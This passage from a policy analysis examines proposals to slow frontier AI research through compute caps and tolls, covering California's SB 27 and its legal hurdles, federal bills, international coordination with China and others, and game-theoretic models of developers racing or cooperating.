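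A sponsor can't avoid the two-thirds rule by giving a tax another name. Proposition 26, which voters approved in 2010, defines a tax as any charge the state imposes, with a few exceptions. One exception covers the reasonable cost of regulation, such as licensing, inspections and audits. If someone disputes a charge, the state must prove that it is not a tax, that it is no more than the cost of the government activity it funds, and that each payer's share is fairly related to the burdens that payer creates or the benefits it receives.

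A regulatory fee could therefore pay for SB 27's auditors but could not work as a toll. If oversight cost $100 million a year and the covered companies spent $200 billion on compute, the fee would be 0.05% of their compute costs, far below the 73% tax needed for a six-month delay.

Fines for breaking the law are another exception, so the legislature can create them by simple majority. A legislature that can't get two-thirds of the vote for a toll therefore has some reason to set a strict cap with a moderate fine for each excess chip-hour. But if the law openly let developers exceed the cap whenever they paid, a court might decide that the fine was really a tax.

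It is uncertain whether a permit auction would count as a tax. In 2017, a California appeals court ruled that the state's auctions of carbon permits were not a tax, partly because buyers received something valuable that they could trade. But the court applied the law as it stood before Proposition 26, because the legislature had authorised the carbon programme in 2006. A new auction of compute permits would be judged under Proposition 26's stricter definition of a tax.

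SB 27's start date takes away much of the cap's advantage. A law that the legislature passes in its 2027 regular session normally takes effect on 1 January 2028. To take effect by April 2027, SB 27 would normally have to be an urgency statute, which, like a tax, needs a two-thirds vote in each house. Legislators could instead attach the limits to a budget bill, which can take effect immediately with a simple majority, but they usually pass the main budget in June. Supporters may therefore have to either win more votes or accept a delay of up to nine months.

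Past votes suggest a two-thirds majority would be possible but difficult. The Assembly passed SB 1047, an earlier and broader AI safety bill, by 48 votes to 16 in 2024, and the Senate passed it by 30 to 9, according to *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, an encyclopaedia entry on the bill. With the same votes, a tax or an urgency statute would have passed the Senate but fallen six votes short in the Assembly. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records a final Senate vote of 29 to 8 for SB 53, also above two-thirds.

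Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 but signed SB 53, which had no provision for slowing anyone down. His successor, Xavier Becerra, will decide on any bill that passes in 2027. Both men support new AI rules, but Becerra might not sign a cap on research. Mowshowitz thinks SB 27 would have been far outside mainstream politics a year ago but that events since then have made it plausible. The Assembly's speaker has co-authored AB 1, which is a good sign for that bill but weaker evidence that SB 27 will pass.

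Some employees of the companies that SB 27 would restrict have welcomed it. Mowshowitz lists Jason Wolfe and Leo Gao of OpenAI among them. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind hopes that Google will support both bills. Roon, a well-known commentator on AI, has doubts about limiting research to a fraction of compute. These personal views don't commit any company.

### The federal bills

None of the main federal proposals includes a standing cap on research compute or a deployment lag. Most are about transparency, safety plans and emergencies.

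In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

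The FRONTIER Act, which followed in July, has more force. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on LessWrong, it would impose reporting duties on any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations. A developer with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also have to publish a safety framework and undergo an independent audit every year. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, includes security and evaluation in that spending, so a company's safety work could help push it over the threshold.

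Under the FRONTIER Act, the largest developers would have to hire a licensed outside verifier with access to unredacted records. If the verifier decided that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter for a possible emergency order, according to the *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office. The act does not set a compute cap, but these verifiers could one day audit one.

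The AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan House bill, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a developer to slow or shut down a frontier model after a serious incident, such as a loss of control (TechRepublic, *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI*, 2026). *House AI kill switch bill unveiled*, from Rep. Lieu's office, puts the maximum fine at $20 million a day, 20 times SB 27's fixed amount. Paying that fine would still be cheaper for the developer in the earlier example than obeying a 15% cap.

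In September, senators were discussing a "duty of care" that would let the commerce secretary ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The government could also block models it considered unsafe, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Such a block might slow research indirectly, since a company has less reason to train a model it may not be allowed to release. But the company could still use the model internally unless the block covered that too.

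The proposals Amodei set out for Anthropic on 30 November come closer to a compulsory slowdown because they include a speed limit on self-improving AI. OpenAI also supports mandatory national safety requirements. A national law would spare developers from following different rules in different states and stop them from escaping a limit by leaving California. But if it replaced SB 27 without setting its own limit, it would speed up research compared with leaving the matter to California.

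### Is 10^25 operations too low?

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, responded to Amodei's appeal by objecting to a proposed safety threshold of 10^25 operations. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that he put the threshold at about one-hundredth of the compute of leading models. He argued that it would therefore cover start-ups and independent developers, which can't absorb compliance costs as easily as the leading companies can.

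Sacks is right that smaller companies can reach this threshold. A training run of 10^25 operations costs a little under $20 million if an H100 costs $2 an hour and runs at 30% of its top speed. The price will keep falling as chips improve. The compute used in frontier runs is growing fivefold a year, so a fixed threshold that covers only the leaders today would later also cover companies about three years behind them.

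But the objection hardly applies to SB 27's cap, because the cap binds a company only if it also spends over $1 billion a year on frontier R&D. A start-up that spent $20 million on one training run would be far below that. Sacks's argument is stronger against a rule based only on model size. Mowshowitz makes a related point in response to the charge that the California bills favour the leading labs, noting that these are the labs the bills restrict.

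Sacks thinks that 10^25 is too low, while Lifland and colleagues think that an exemption below it leaves out too much research. Both could be right, because they object to different uses of the number. A legislature could choose which companies to regulate by their spending, then count all of those companies' AI research, whatever the size of the model. This would spare start-ups and close the loophole for small models.

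### Who could stop California

The draft Great American AI Act would bar states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years. SB 27 closely fits that description. If Congress passed the draft in 2027, California could not enforce SB 27's cap until 2030, when the period the state bill is meant to slow might be over. According to Newsweek, nobody had formally introduced the draft by early December, but the next Congress begins on 3 January.

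The FRONTIER Act would override state law on only three functions, so SB 27's cap would have a better chance of surviving. The draft that Stan describes would also override state AI laws. Federal override often comes up in bargaining over AI because companies want a single set of rules and may accept stricter ones in return. Congress resisted it in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

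President Trump is another obstacle to a federal slowdown. His administration has argued that heavy restrictions could make the United States less competitive in AI, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*, from Rep. Lieu's office. If Trump vetoed a compulsory slowdown, Congress would need a two-thirds vote in both houses to override him.

The president can't veto a state law, which is a large part of SB 27's appeal. But in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The task force or the companies could argue that California was regulating research in other states, since many of the data centres are outside California. The Supreme Court made such arguments harder to win in 2023, when it upheld California's rules on how farmers in other states raise pigs. However, those rules applied only to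 pork sold in California, while SB 27 would restrict research that a company might never sell.

### What polls show about votes

Americans seem more willing than their president to accept slower AI development. In April and May 2025, Gallup asked about 3,100 adults to choose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, and developing AI as quickly as possible, even with fewer rules. Eighty percent chose the rules and 9% chose faster development. New taxes are popular too, judging by the battleground-state poll that Ramzanali cites.

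Neither result shows that voters want a cap or a toll on frontier research. The Gallup question presented slower progress as a side effect of rules that most people would like anyway, and it predates the incidents and rapid progress of 2026. The tax question included large technology companies, which many people might want to tax for reasons unrelated to AI. Support could also fall once opponents warn voters about lost jobs or Chinese competition.

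Polls are also a weak guide to how legislators will vote, because few people choose a candidate based on AI policy and companies can lobby hard on the details. The votes on SB 1047 and SB 53 are better evidence, though neither bill proposed a cap on research.

Public opinion would matter more directly if supporters put a toll on the ballot. California voters can pass a state tax initiative with a simple majority, while the legislature needs a two-thirds vote to pass a tax. But the next regular election for such a measure is in November 2028, more than a year and a half after SB 27's cap is meant to start.

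## Whether China and other countries would take part

A toll that only one country charges may push frontier development into countries that don't charge it. Economists call this leakage, and usually measure it as the share of the reduction at home that reappears abroad. If a toll led American developers to use 400,000 fewer chips for research, and foreign developers used 100,000 more as a result, leakage would be 25%.

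### What could move, and how quickly

Computing workloads can move abroad fastest. A developer can copy its models and data to a foreign data centre within days and train there if it finds enough idle chips, which it seldom would while compute is as scarce as it is now.

New chips matter more, because developers buy them so quickly that they don't need to move the old ones. If a company's compute triples every year and all its new chips go abroad, 42% of its compute will be abroad after six months and two-thirds after a year. In practice the shift would take longer, since a large data centre with its own power supply often takes more than a year to build.

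Investors can move money in a day, but they would need a foreign developer worth funding, and the five best-resourced developers are all American. Staff would take months to move because of visas and families. Even a few dozen could help a foreign lab a great deal by bringing an American lab's methods with them, though their departure would hardly slow the American lab.

A toll can also help foreign developers even if no development moves abroad. If American labs buy fewer chips, the price falls and buyers elsewhere can afford more. Export controls keep Chinese firms from buying most of the best chips, but not every foreign developer faces those controls.

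How much AI development would move abroad to avoid a toll depends heavily on what the toll covers. A company could easily escape a tax on American data centres by building elsewhere. But if the toll covered all the R&D compute that an American company controls, wherever the chips are, building a data centre in Brazil would not reduce the bill. The company would have to move its headquarters and ownership out of reach of American law, which would be slow, and the government could make it very expensive.

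The United States already regulates some computing in other countries. In November 2026 it issued a rule to stop Chinese firms from getting round chip controls by renting computing power in third countries, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centres now need a licence for advanced chips if they provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China. Sellers also need licences to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand.

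The second requirement exempts qualifying American-owned buyers, so it would not stop an American lab from moving its research to Brazil to avoid a toll. But exporters have to report these exempt sales, and a toll collector could use the reports to find out where American companies' chips are.

### A toll in the United States alone

Even with no leakage, foreign developers would continue their own work, and the closest rivals are Chinese. In August 2026, AI Futures Project put the American lead at about four to eight months. It estimated that China would take about a year to catch up if American work stopped altogether. Catching up would take longer than the current lead because Chinese companies make much of their progress by training on the outputs of American models (distillation) and by using algorithms that Americans discovered. Together, these estimates imply that an American halt would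 slow Chinese progress to between a third and two-thirds of its present pace.

The estimated lead is consistent with an independent calculation by Epoch AI. At the start of 2026, it used its capabilities index to calculate that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a gap ranging from 4 to 14 months. The index covers models that outsiders can test, so if American companies keep their best models to themselves, as Anthropic has begun to do, the measured gap could shrink while the real one stayed the same.

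A simple model shows how much delay the American lead could allow. Suppose the lead is six months and American progress slows to some fraction of its usual pace. Chinese progress either continues as before or slows by half as much as American progress does, because there is less to copy.

| American pace | Time until China catches up if its pace is unchanged | Time until China catches up if it slows too |
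|---|---|---|
| 0% (a halt) | 6 months | 12 months |
| 50% | 12 months | 24 months |
| 75% | 24 months | 48 months |

When China catches up, American developers are 6 months behind their original schedule in the first case and 12 months behind in the second, whatever pace they chose. After that, Chinese labs set the pace of the frontier, and a stricter American toll would add no further delay. A gentler toll spreads the same delay over more time. This agrees with the AI Futures Project's view that pacing in one country can gain at most a year or so, while an international agreement could gain years and perhaps decades.

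A 15% cap on capability research would cause an estimated delay of nine months to a year, which would use up most or all of the American lead. If copying matters less than the AI Futures Project thinks, the lead would run out before the cap had its full effect.

The copying argument also depends on who can use American models. A limit that pushes developers to serve more customers, like the group's own 70% minimum for external inference, leaves their models open to distillation. If developers kept their newest models internal, rivals would have less to learn from, but customers couldn't use those models either.

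AI Futures Project makes another argument that doesn't depend on distillation. American companies can't yet protect their models from the spy agencies of a country like China, so if they race to build very capable AI, China might steal it almost immediately. If the companies slowed down and spent the time on security, they might end up with a larger lead in very capable AI. This is plausible, but only if the security work succeeds. Otherwise, they would lose time and their models would still be easy to steal.

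ITIF argues, by contrast, that a compute tax in the United States would weaken American leadership while doing little to slow AI worldwide. That seems right about a tax on American data centres, but less convincing about a toll on frontier developers, at least for the first year, because nobody else is ready to take their place. ITIF is still right that the toll would reduce the American lead. People who think the leading country will decide how AI is used may not want to give up six months of that lead for a one-year delay.

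AI Futures Project answers that the United States could speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent. Under a limit on the share of compute used for research, developers would keep their chips and could return them to research within days, whereas developers that a tax had stopped from buying chips would have to order more and wait. This overhang makes a limit risky, but it also lets the leader accelerate when it needs to, so a country worried about a rival should prefer a share limit to a tax.

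### What the United States, China and Britain have said

Presidents Trump and Xi have discussed AI at two summits since September. At the White House on 24 September, Xi urged safeguards and Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). They agreed to set up an AI safety channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The White House said they also agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

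Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi again called for human control of AI. In its account of the meeting, China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details.

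Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and Xi wanted humans always involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

Britain wants a broader agreement. Prime Minister Andy Burnham plans to use the country's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to negotiate a "Manchester Compact", and the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists its four guardrails:

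- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Britain is putting an international agreement on AI regulation ahead of its own dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of Politico's reporting, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a tight timetable as obstacles to the agreement.

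None of these statements commits a government to slow down or pay a toll. A government could insist on human control over every AI system and still build more capable systems as fast as it can. Requiring a person to approve military strikes does not limit the number of chips used to train the model. Britain's third guardrail comes closest to part of a toll, because outside experts with access to developers could also check their compute records. Britain's AI Security Institute plans to publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, and a common way of counting research compute would be a useful addition.

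### The American charge on chips for China

The United States has charged for AI computing power that crosses a border. In April 2025, it barred Nvidia from selling its H20 chip to China. It relented after Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from such sales. When the government allowed sales of the more powerful H200, it raised its share to 25%. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified that Trump first asked for 50%, Huang suggested 15%, and Trump settled on 25% (Cameron, 2026, *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*).

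The first arrangement had a doubtful legal basis. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the export-control law of 2018 forbids fees for processing export licences. The second avoids this problem by making the charge an import tariff. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and the chips pass through the United States on their way to China, as AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) describes. The tariff rests on Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security. An American toll on chips bound for other countries would face the same constitutional ban and might also have to be charged as an import tariff.

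The Commerce Department approved the sale of nearly 580,000 H200s, with about a third of the raw computing power OpenAI had at the end of 2025. But *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that an American official told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" had reached China and Hong Kong. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that China began admitting the chips case by case in August and required most of each company's allowance to stay outside the mainland.

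Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, so a 25% tariff on the full price would have raised about $600 million. These sales were about 2.1% of its revenue, according to *黃仁勳一走風向就變了！代理執行長證實：輝達H200停止銷往中國* (黃, 2026). On 17 November, the company said it had stopped shipping the chips. It did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent.

The charge probably had little to do with the low sales. AsiaOne reports that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong in November because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. (That number is hard to reconcile with $2.4 billion in sales, which would be only $4,000 a chip, so either Nvidia recorded many of the sales in other quarters or one of the figures is misleading.) Jacob Feldgoise, a Georgetown researcher quoted in Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China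 after Huang's exit* (2026), thinks Beijing would rather build demand for China's own chips.

The case shows that a company will give up a quarter of its revenue from a product if it otherwise couldn't sell it at all. Huang said that Nvidia would "of course comply" with the same charge on its more advanced Blackwell chips. But the charge replaced a ban, so it did not work as a toll. Suppose Nvidia had passed the whole charge on to Chinese buyers, and their compute would otherwise have tripled each year. The charge would then have set them back about two and a half months compared with untaxed chips, while having no chips at all would have set them back much further.

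It also gave the government a financial interest in the sales its controls were meant to restrict. The same conflict arises when a government comes to depend on an AI tax. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi objected to gambling with national security to raise revenue.

### The charge on ships' emissions

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, has come close to adopting a worldwide charge. Its member states approved a draft, the Net-Zero Framework, in April 2025. The draft sets two targets for emissions per unit of energy in a ship's fuel, one stricter than the other, and both tighten over time. A ship that misses either target would have to buy "remedial units", and would pay more if it missed both.

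The draft would charge ships $100 for each tonne of emissions between the two targets and $380 for each tonne above the looser one. A ship with 2,000 tonnes in the first band and 1,000 in the second would owe $580,000. This structure resembles felipecalerof's progressive tax on research compute. The payments would go into a fund that helps developing countries clean up their shipping.

Most countries supported the design of a global fee on shipping emissions, but the United States threatened sanctions and visa restrictions against countries that backed the fee, according to ABC News' *Countries again delay decision on global fee for shipping emissions* (2026). In October 2025, member states voted 57 to 49 for a Saudi motion to postpone adoption by a year.

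The IMO's Net-Zero Framework survived a round of talks in September 2026 largely intact (Schuler, 2026, *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks*), but on 4 December the IMO put off the decision again. World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026) blames a handful of countries. The IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, said that forcing a vote at the expense of unity could make the rules harder to carry out (Gao, 2026, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*).

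Negotiators will instead work from a weaker outline. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) explains that the outline starts with a single target, which splits into two at an unspecified date. The rules would take effect in 2029 at the earliest, with compliance from 2030. Shipping companies could invest in projects to cut emissions instead of paying into the fund, and since those projects could earn a return, a company might profit from missing its target. A toll that AI developers could pay by investing in their own safety products would have the same flaw. The United States has proposed a voluntary reward scheme in place of a mandatory price.

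The American government's opposition to a shipping charge is discouraging for a worldwide toll on AI. The United States has a fairly small stake in shipping, and it would have far more to lose from a toll on its leading technology companies. A shipping charge might work without American participation, but an AI toll couldn't, since the companies that matter most are American.

But a toll on frontier AI would need fewer countries to enforce it than a shipping charge does. Shipowners can register their vessels in almost any country, so nearly every country has to enforce a shipping charge. A frontier toll would cover most of the frontier if only the United States and China enforced it. If a later American government wanted a toll, it could press other countries to join with the same threats the present government used to keep them out of the shipping charge.

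China supports the shipping framework, which shows that it doesn't reject international charges on principle. But the framework would benefit China in a way that a toll on AI would not, because Chinese shipyards build more than half of the world's new ships and would gain orders if owners had to replace old ones.

### What could draw other countries in

A country that charges a toll could also put a charge on imported AI services, unless their developers had already paid a similar toll at home. The EU's carbon border charge works this way for goods such as steel and cement. Suppose a foreign developer uses $10 billion of research compute a year and makes 20% of its sales in a country with a 50% toll. A border charge on that share of its research would cost it $1 billion. The developer's own government would have a reason to join, because it could charge a toll itself and keep the $1 billion.

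However, the charge would slow the developer much less than a full toll. It would raise the cost of research by only 10%, causing a delay of about one month instead of four and a half if compute triples every year. It would barely affect Chinese companies that sell little in the United States. It also wouldn't cover open-weight models, because the developer can give them away without selling anything across a border.

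Sharing revenue could attract countries that have no frontier labs. Christoph suggests this for permit auctions, and the shipping fund was meant to work the same way. If a toll raised $40 billion and 20 countries split a tenth of it, each would get $200 million a year. That might be enough for a country that expects no other income from AI. It would probably not be enough for the United Arab Emirates or Brazil, which could hope to attract data centres worth many billions by staying out. Leakage is also most likely in these countries.

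Access to chips would be a stronger incentive for them. Malaysia or Brazil might agree to enforce a toll in return for an exemption from the new American licence requirement. The licences could also require data-centre operators to report how much compute each customer uses for research. If the United States offered this to all five countries covered by the rule, it would close several of the most likely routes for leakage.

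China is harder to win over with chips. Its refusal of most H200s suggests that it puts self-sufficiency ahead of buying older American chips. It might want better ones, since every leading Chinese AI model shows signs of training on Nvidia's banned Grace Blackwell chips, perhaps in data centres outside China, according to Technopolis News. But better chips would speed up Chinese research, and the United States could not take them back if China left the agreement. Delivering them in small batches, each after a period of verified compliance, would be safer.

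Each country would also need to be sure that the other had no hidden data centres. AI Futures Project expects this to require tools as well as auditors, such as hardware that monitors the traffic between chips, because a state can evade checks that a company can't. If the two countries reached an agreement before this equipment was ready, each might have to switch off most of its AI chips for a while. The equipment is worth developing even while neither government wants a toll, since it would make a later agreement quicker to start and much less disruptive. China might still refuse to join unless the United States was bound too, and an agreement with a participation threshold could assure each side that the other would be bound.

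## What each kind of developer would gain or lose by joining

Developers face much the same problem as countries, since each may prefer a joint slowdown to a race but still gain by staying out of the slowdown. Suppose two developers must each decide whether to join an agreement to pay a toll on capability research. The table gives invented figures for what each would earn in a year, in billions of dollars, after allowing for the risk of catastrophe.

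| | B joins | B stays out |
|---|---|---|
| A joins | A earns 10, B earns 10 | A earns 4, B earns 12 |
| A stays out | A earns 12, B earns 4 | A earns 6, B earns 6 |

If B joins, A earns 12 by staying out and 10 by joining. If B stays out, A earns 6 by staying out and 4 by joining. A therefore stays out whatever it expects B to do, and B does the same. They earn 6 each, though they would have earned 10 each if both had joined. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

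Suppose the government charges $3 billion to any developer outside the agreement. Staying out is then worth 9 if the rival joins and 3 if it doesn't, while joining is still worth 10 and 4, so joining is better in both cases. Any charge above $2 billion would make joining the better choice, and neither developer would pay it because both would join.

The charge has to apply even when neither developer has joined. If it started only once somebody had joined, a developer that expected its rival to stay out would earn 6 by staying out too, instead of 4 by joining. Barrett's *International Cooperation and the International Commons* describes the same effect in treaties whose members restrict trade with outsiders. Each country wants to join only if enough others do.

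If the agreement takes effect only when both developers sign, a developer can sign without risking a loss to a rival that openly refuses, even with no charge. It earns 10 if its rival also signs and complies, and 6 if its rival refuses. Refusing always earns 6, so signing leaves a developer worse off only if its rival signs and then cheats. In that case the cheater earns 12 and the honest developer earns 4.

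### Cheating, a prize for being first, and more players

Because developers can hide research, the agreement must set a higher fine for cheating. A developer gains $2 billion by cheating, so if auditors catch one cheat in four, the fine must exceed $8 billion to deter cheating.

A prize for being first has a similar effect. Suppose a developer that races alone takes another $5 billion a year from its restrained rival, so that it earns $17 billion and the rival loses $1 billion. The charge on outsiders would then have to exceed $7 billion, and a charge of $3 billion would leave both developers outside.

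Adding developers causes a different problem, which *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) analysed for treaties. The two-developer game is a case of Barrett's model in which each developer that joins pays 8 and raises every developer's earnings, including its own, by 6. With five developers and the same numbers, each earns 28 if all join, but one that leaves earns 30 if the other four stay.

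A threat by the other four to abandon the agreement if anyone left wouldn't be credible, because they would earn 22 each by carrying on without the leaver and only 6 by abandoning it. An agreement between two of the five is more stable. If one leaves, the other does better by racing, so the leaver's earnings fall from 10 to 6. The self-enforcing agreement therefore covers two developers, while the three outside it earn 18 each.

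All five developers would stay in if each member's restraint were worth much less, say 1.8 to each developer instead of 6. If one left, the other four would each earn only 5.2 by carrying on, less than the 6 they would earn in a race, so they would give up. But full membership would earn each developer just 7. This illustrates Barrett's pessimistic result that a large group can sustain full cooperation without outside enforcement only when cooperation achieves little.

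Barrett assumes that the players are identical, that they can renegotiate, and that no court has authority over them. The last assumption fits countries much better than companies. Barrett points out that firms that cooperate legally can sign contracts that courts will enforce. A law, or an agreement with an antitrust exemption, could therefore keep five developers cooperating when a pledge could not.

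*Links Are Not Enough* (2026), a paper on bargaining among countries, offers some support for thresholds. It concludes that when an agreement requires everyone to join, each signatory is pivotal and will pay up to its full gain, provided that nobody can leave and keep the benefits. But this requirement also gives every participant a veto, so Meta, which rejects a joint slowdown, could block an agreement that needed all five leading developers. An agreement with a threshold of, say, 80% of frontier R&D compute and a charge on outsiders would not depend on any one small participant.

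### What models of the AI race add

*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that accelerating is plausibly a company's best choice whatever its rivals do. A company that accelerates may capture the market if its rivals hold back, and one that holds back may become obsolete if they don't. This is the reasoning of the prisoner's dilemma, but it leaves out how much each company would lose in a disaster that its own speed made more likely.

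*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) includes that loss. In the model, two firms continuously choose how fast to develop, while knowledge of safety advances at a steady, slower speed. Once the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety, a disaster can end both firms' profits. Each firm earns more as its own capability grows and less as its rival's does.

When the risk is low, the firms race. When it is high, a firm gains by slowing down even if its rival keeps racing, so racing is not sustainable. In between, the firms may race or pace, depending on what each expects of the other. Suppose a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 2, its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 1, and safety advances at half the top speed of development. Pacing can then be sustained if the rate of disaster, suitably averaged over a race, exceeds 0.5, and racing becomes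 unsustainable if that rate exceeds 1.

If the risk of catastrophe is moderate, a toll might only have to give each company reason to believe that the others will slow down too. If the risk is low, the toll would have to make racing unprofitable. Companies probably disagree about how high the risk is, and one that thinks catastrophe very unlikely will need a larger charge to make it slow down.

Secrecy makes pacing harder, because a firm can build a longer lead before its rival responds. Anthropic's pause in general releases could add to this problem if the company keeps using unreleased models, since its rivals would see less of its progress. It would help if evaluators reported each company's internal capabilities to the others.

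*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can each stop only once, permanently. If each firm strongly suspects that its rival will never stop, both race until disaster. With more trust, they may stop immediately. At intermediate levels of trust, faster detection can do harm, because each firm would rather wait to see the other stop first. A threshold that stopped both at the same moment would remove the advantage of waiting.

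In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) assume that each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental work.) In their model, firms put more into speed as the number of firms grows, and beyond a critical number they race even though they expect reaching AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in an article from the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it raced, so it may as well try to win.

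In their model, giving firms fewer resources always delays AGI, but when there are few firms, it can also make AGI more dangerous on arrival, because the firms have less to spend on safety. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) finds that, among similar competitors, more expensive compute promotes safety only if extra inputs improve performance faster than they improve safety. Both results favour exempting safety research from the toll.

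The models differ on how much one company can achieve by slowing down alone. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if a firm credibly commits to slowing down, its rivals should slow down too. Gan finds a weaker response. In Gan's model, three racing labs finish the takeoff in 18 months, with an assumed 75% chance of catastrophe. The common rule that would maximize their joint payoff lengthens the takeoff to 69 months and lowers the chance of catastrophe to 6%. If only one lab follows that rule, the other two cut capability research from 50% of their compute to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 57%. One lab therefore achieves about 27% of what the common rule would.

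That common rule would nearly halt capability research, leaving it 0.06% of compute. Gan also ignores what the labs would earn from customers in the meantime. If the delay is limited to a year, the best common rule lowers the risk to 47%. The more reliable point is that each lab gains from speeding up when the others follow the rule, so an unenforced pledge would not last.

### A fee that labs might choose to pay

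*Self-Funded Pigovian Matchmaker as a Mechanism for De-Escalating the AGI Race* proposes a scheme meant to work without a government. A matchmaker with no stake in the race would arrange deals in which labs share chips, data or discoveries. The deals would speed up research, so the matchmaker would charge a fee equal to the expected harm from the speed-up and spend the money on alignment research.

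Suppose, with invented numbers, that a deal is worth $5 billion to each of two labs, but finding the right terms and checking each other's compliance would cost each of them $6 billion. They would not make the deal on their own. If the matchmaker could arrange it at low cost and charged each lab $2 billion, each would come out $3 billion ahead. The labs could avoid the fee by dealing directly next time, but the matchmaker would then exclude them from later deals. The prospect of exclusion should deter them if they expect enough later deals.

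In the underlying model, the value of each lab's AI changes randomly, and a lab deploys its AI when that value reaches a threshold. A catastrophe would hurt the leader and the follower equally, so the expected harm doesn't affect the choice between going first and going second. The labs can therefore race to deploy even when both expect to lose by deploying. The proposal calls the range of values where this happens the "Suicide Region" and proves that the fees eventually eliminate it if the research they fund doesn't also make models more capable.

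The scheme fails if too much of that research advances capabilities, no matter how many deals are arranged. Progress is also slow when safety research starts from a low base, and doubling the flow of deals then shortens the time to close the region by only about 29%. The matchmaker has to start well before AI becomes valuable enough to trigger deployment.

The greater weakness is that the fee applies only to the extra speed the matchmaker creates. A lab that makes no deals pays nothing and races as before. Paying for harm also doesn't undo it unless the alignment research it funds improves safety quickly enough. The useful idea is to attach a charge to something labs want. A government could legally protect companies that cooperate on safety only if they join a toll.

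### What might win over each party

On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Gan describes its four layers: internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and sets no limit on the speed of AI development. It shows that all six companies will accept some shared oversight, but it is little evidence of whether they would accept a toll.

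**A leader with large revenue.** Anthropic or OpenAI could afford a moderate toll but might lose much of its lead. In the earlier example with three tax bands, the toll cut the larger developer's lead by more than three months. A leader would want close followers to pay too, and would probably prefer a share limit to a tax. Anthropic recommends a longer wait for everyone than it imposes on itself, which suggests that it cares a good deal about what rivals do. Bueno de Mesquita notes that a firm may support common rules out of self-interest, because the rules relieve the pressure to cut corners.

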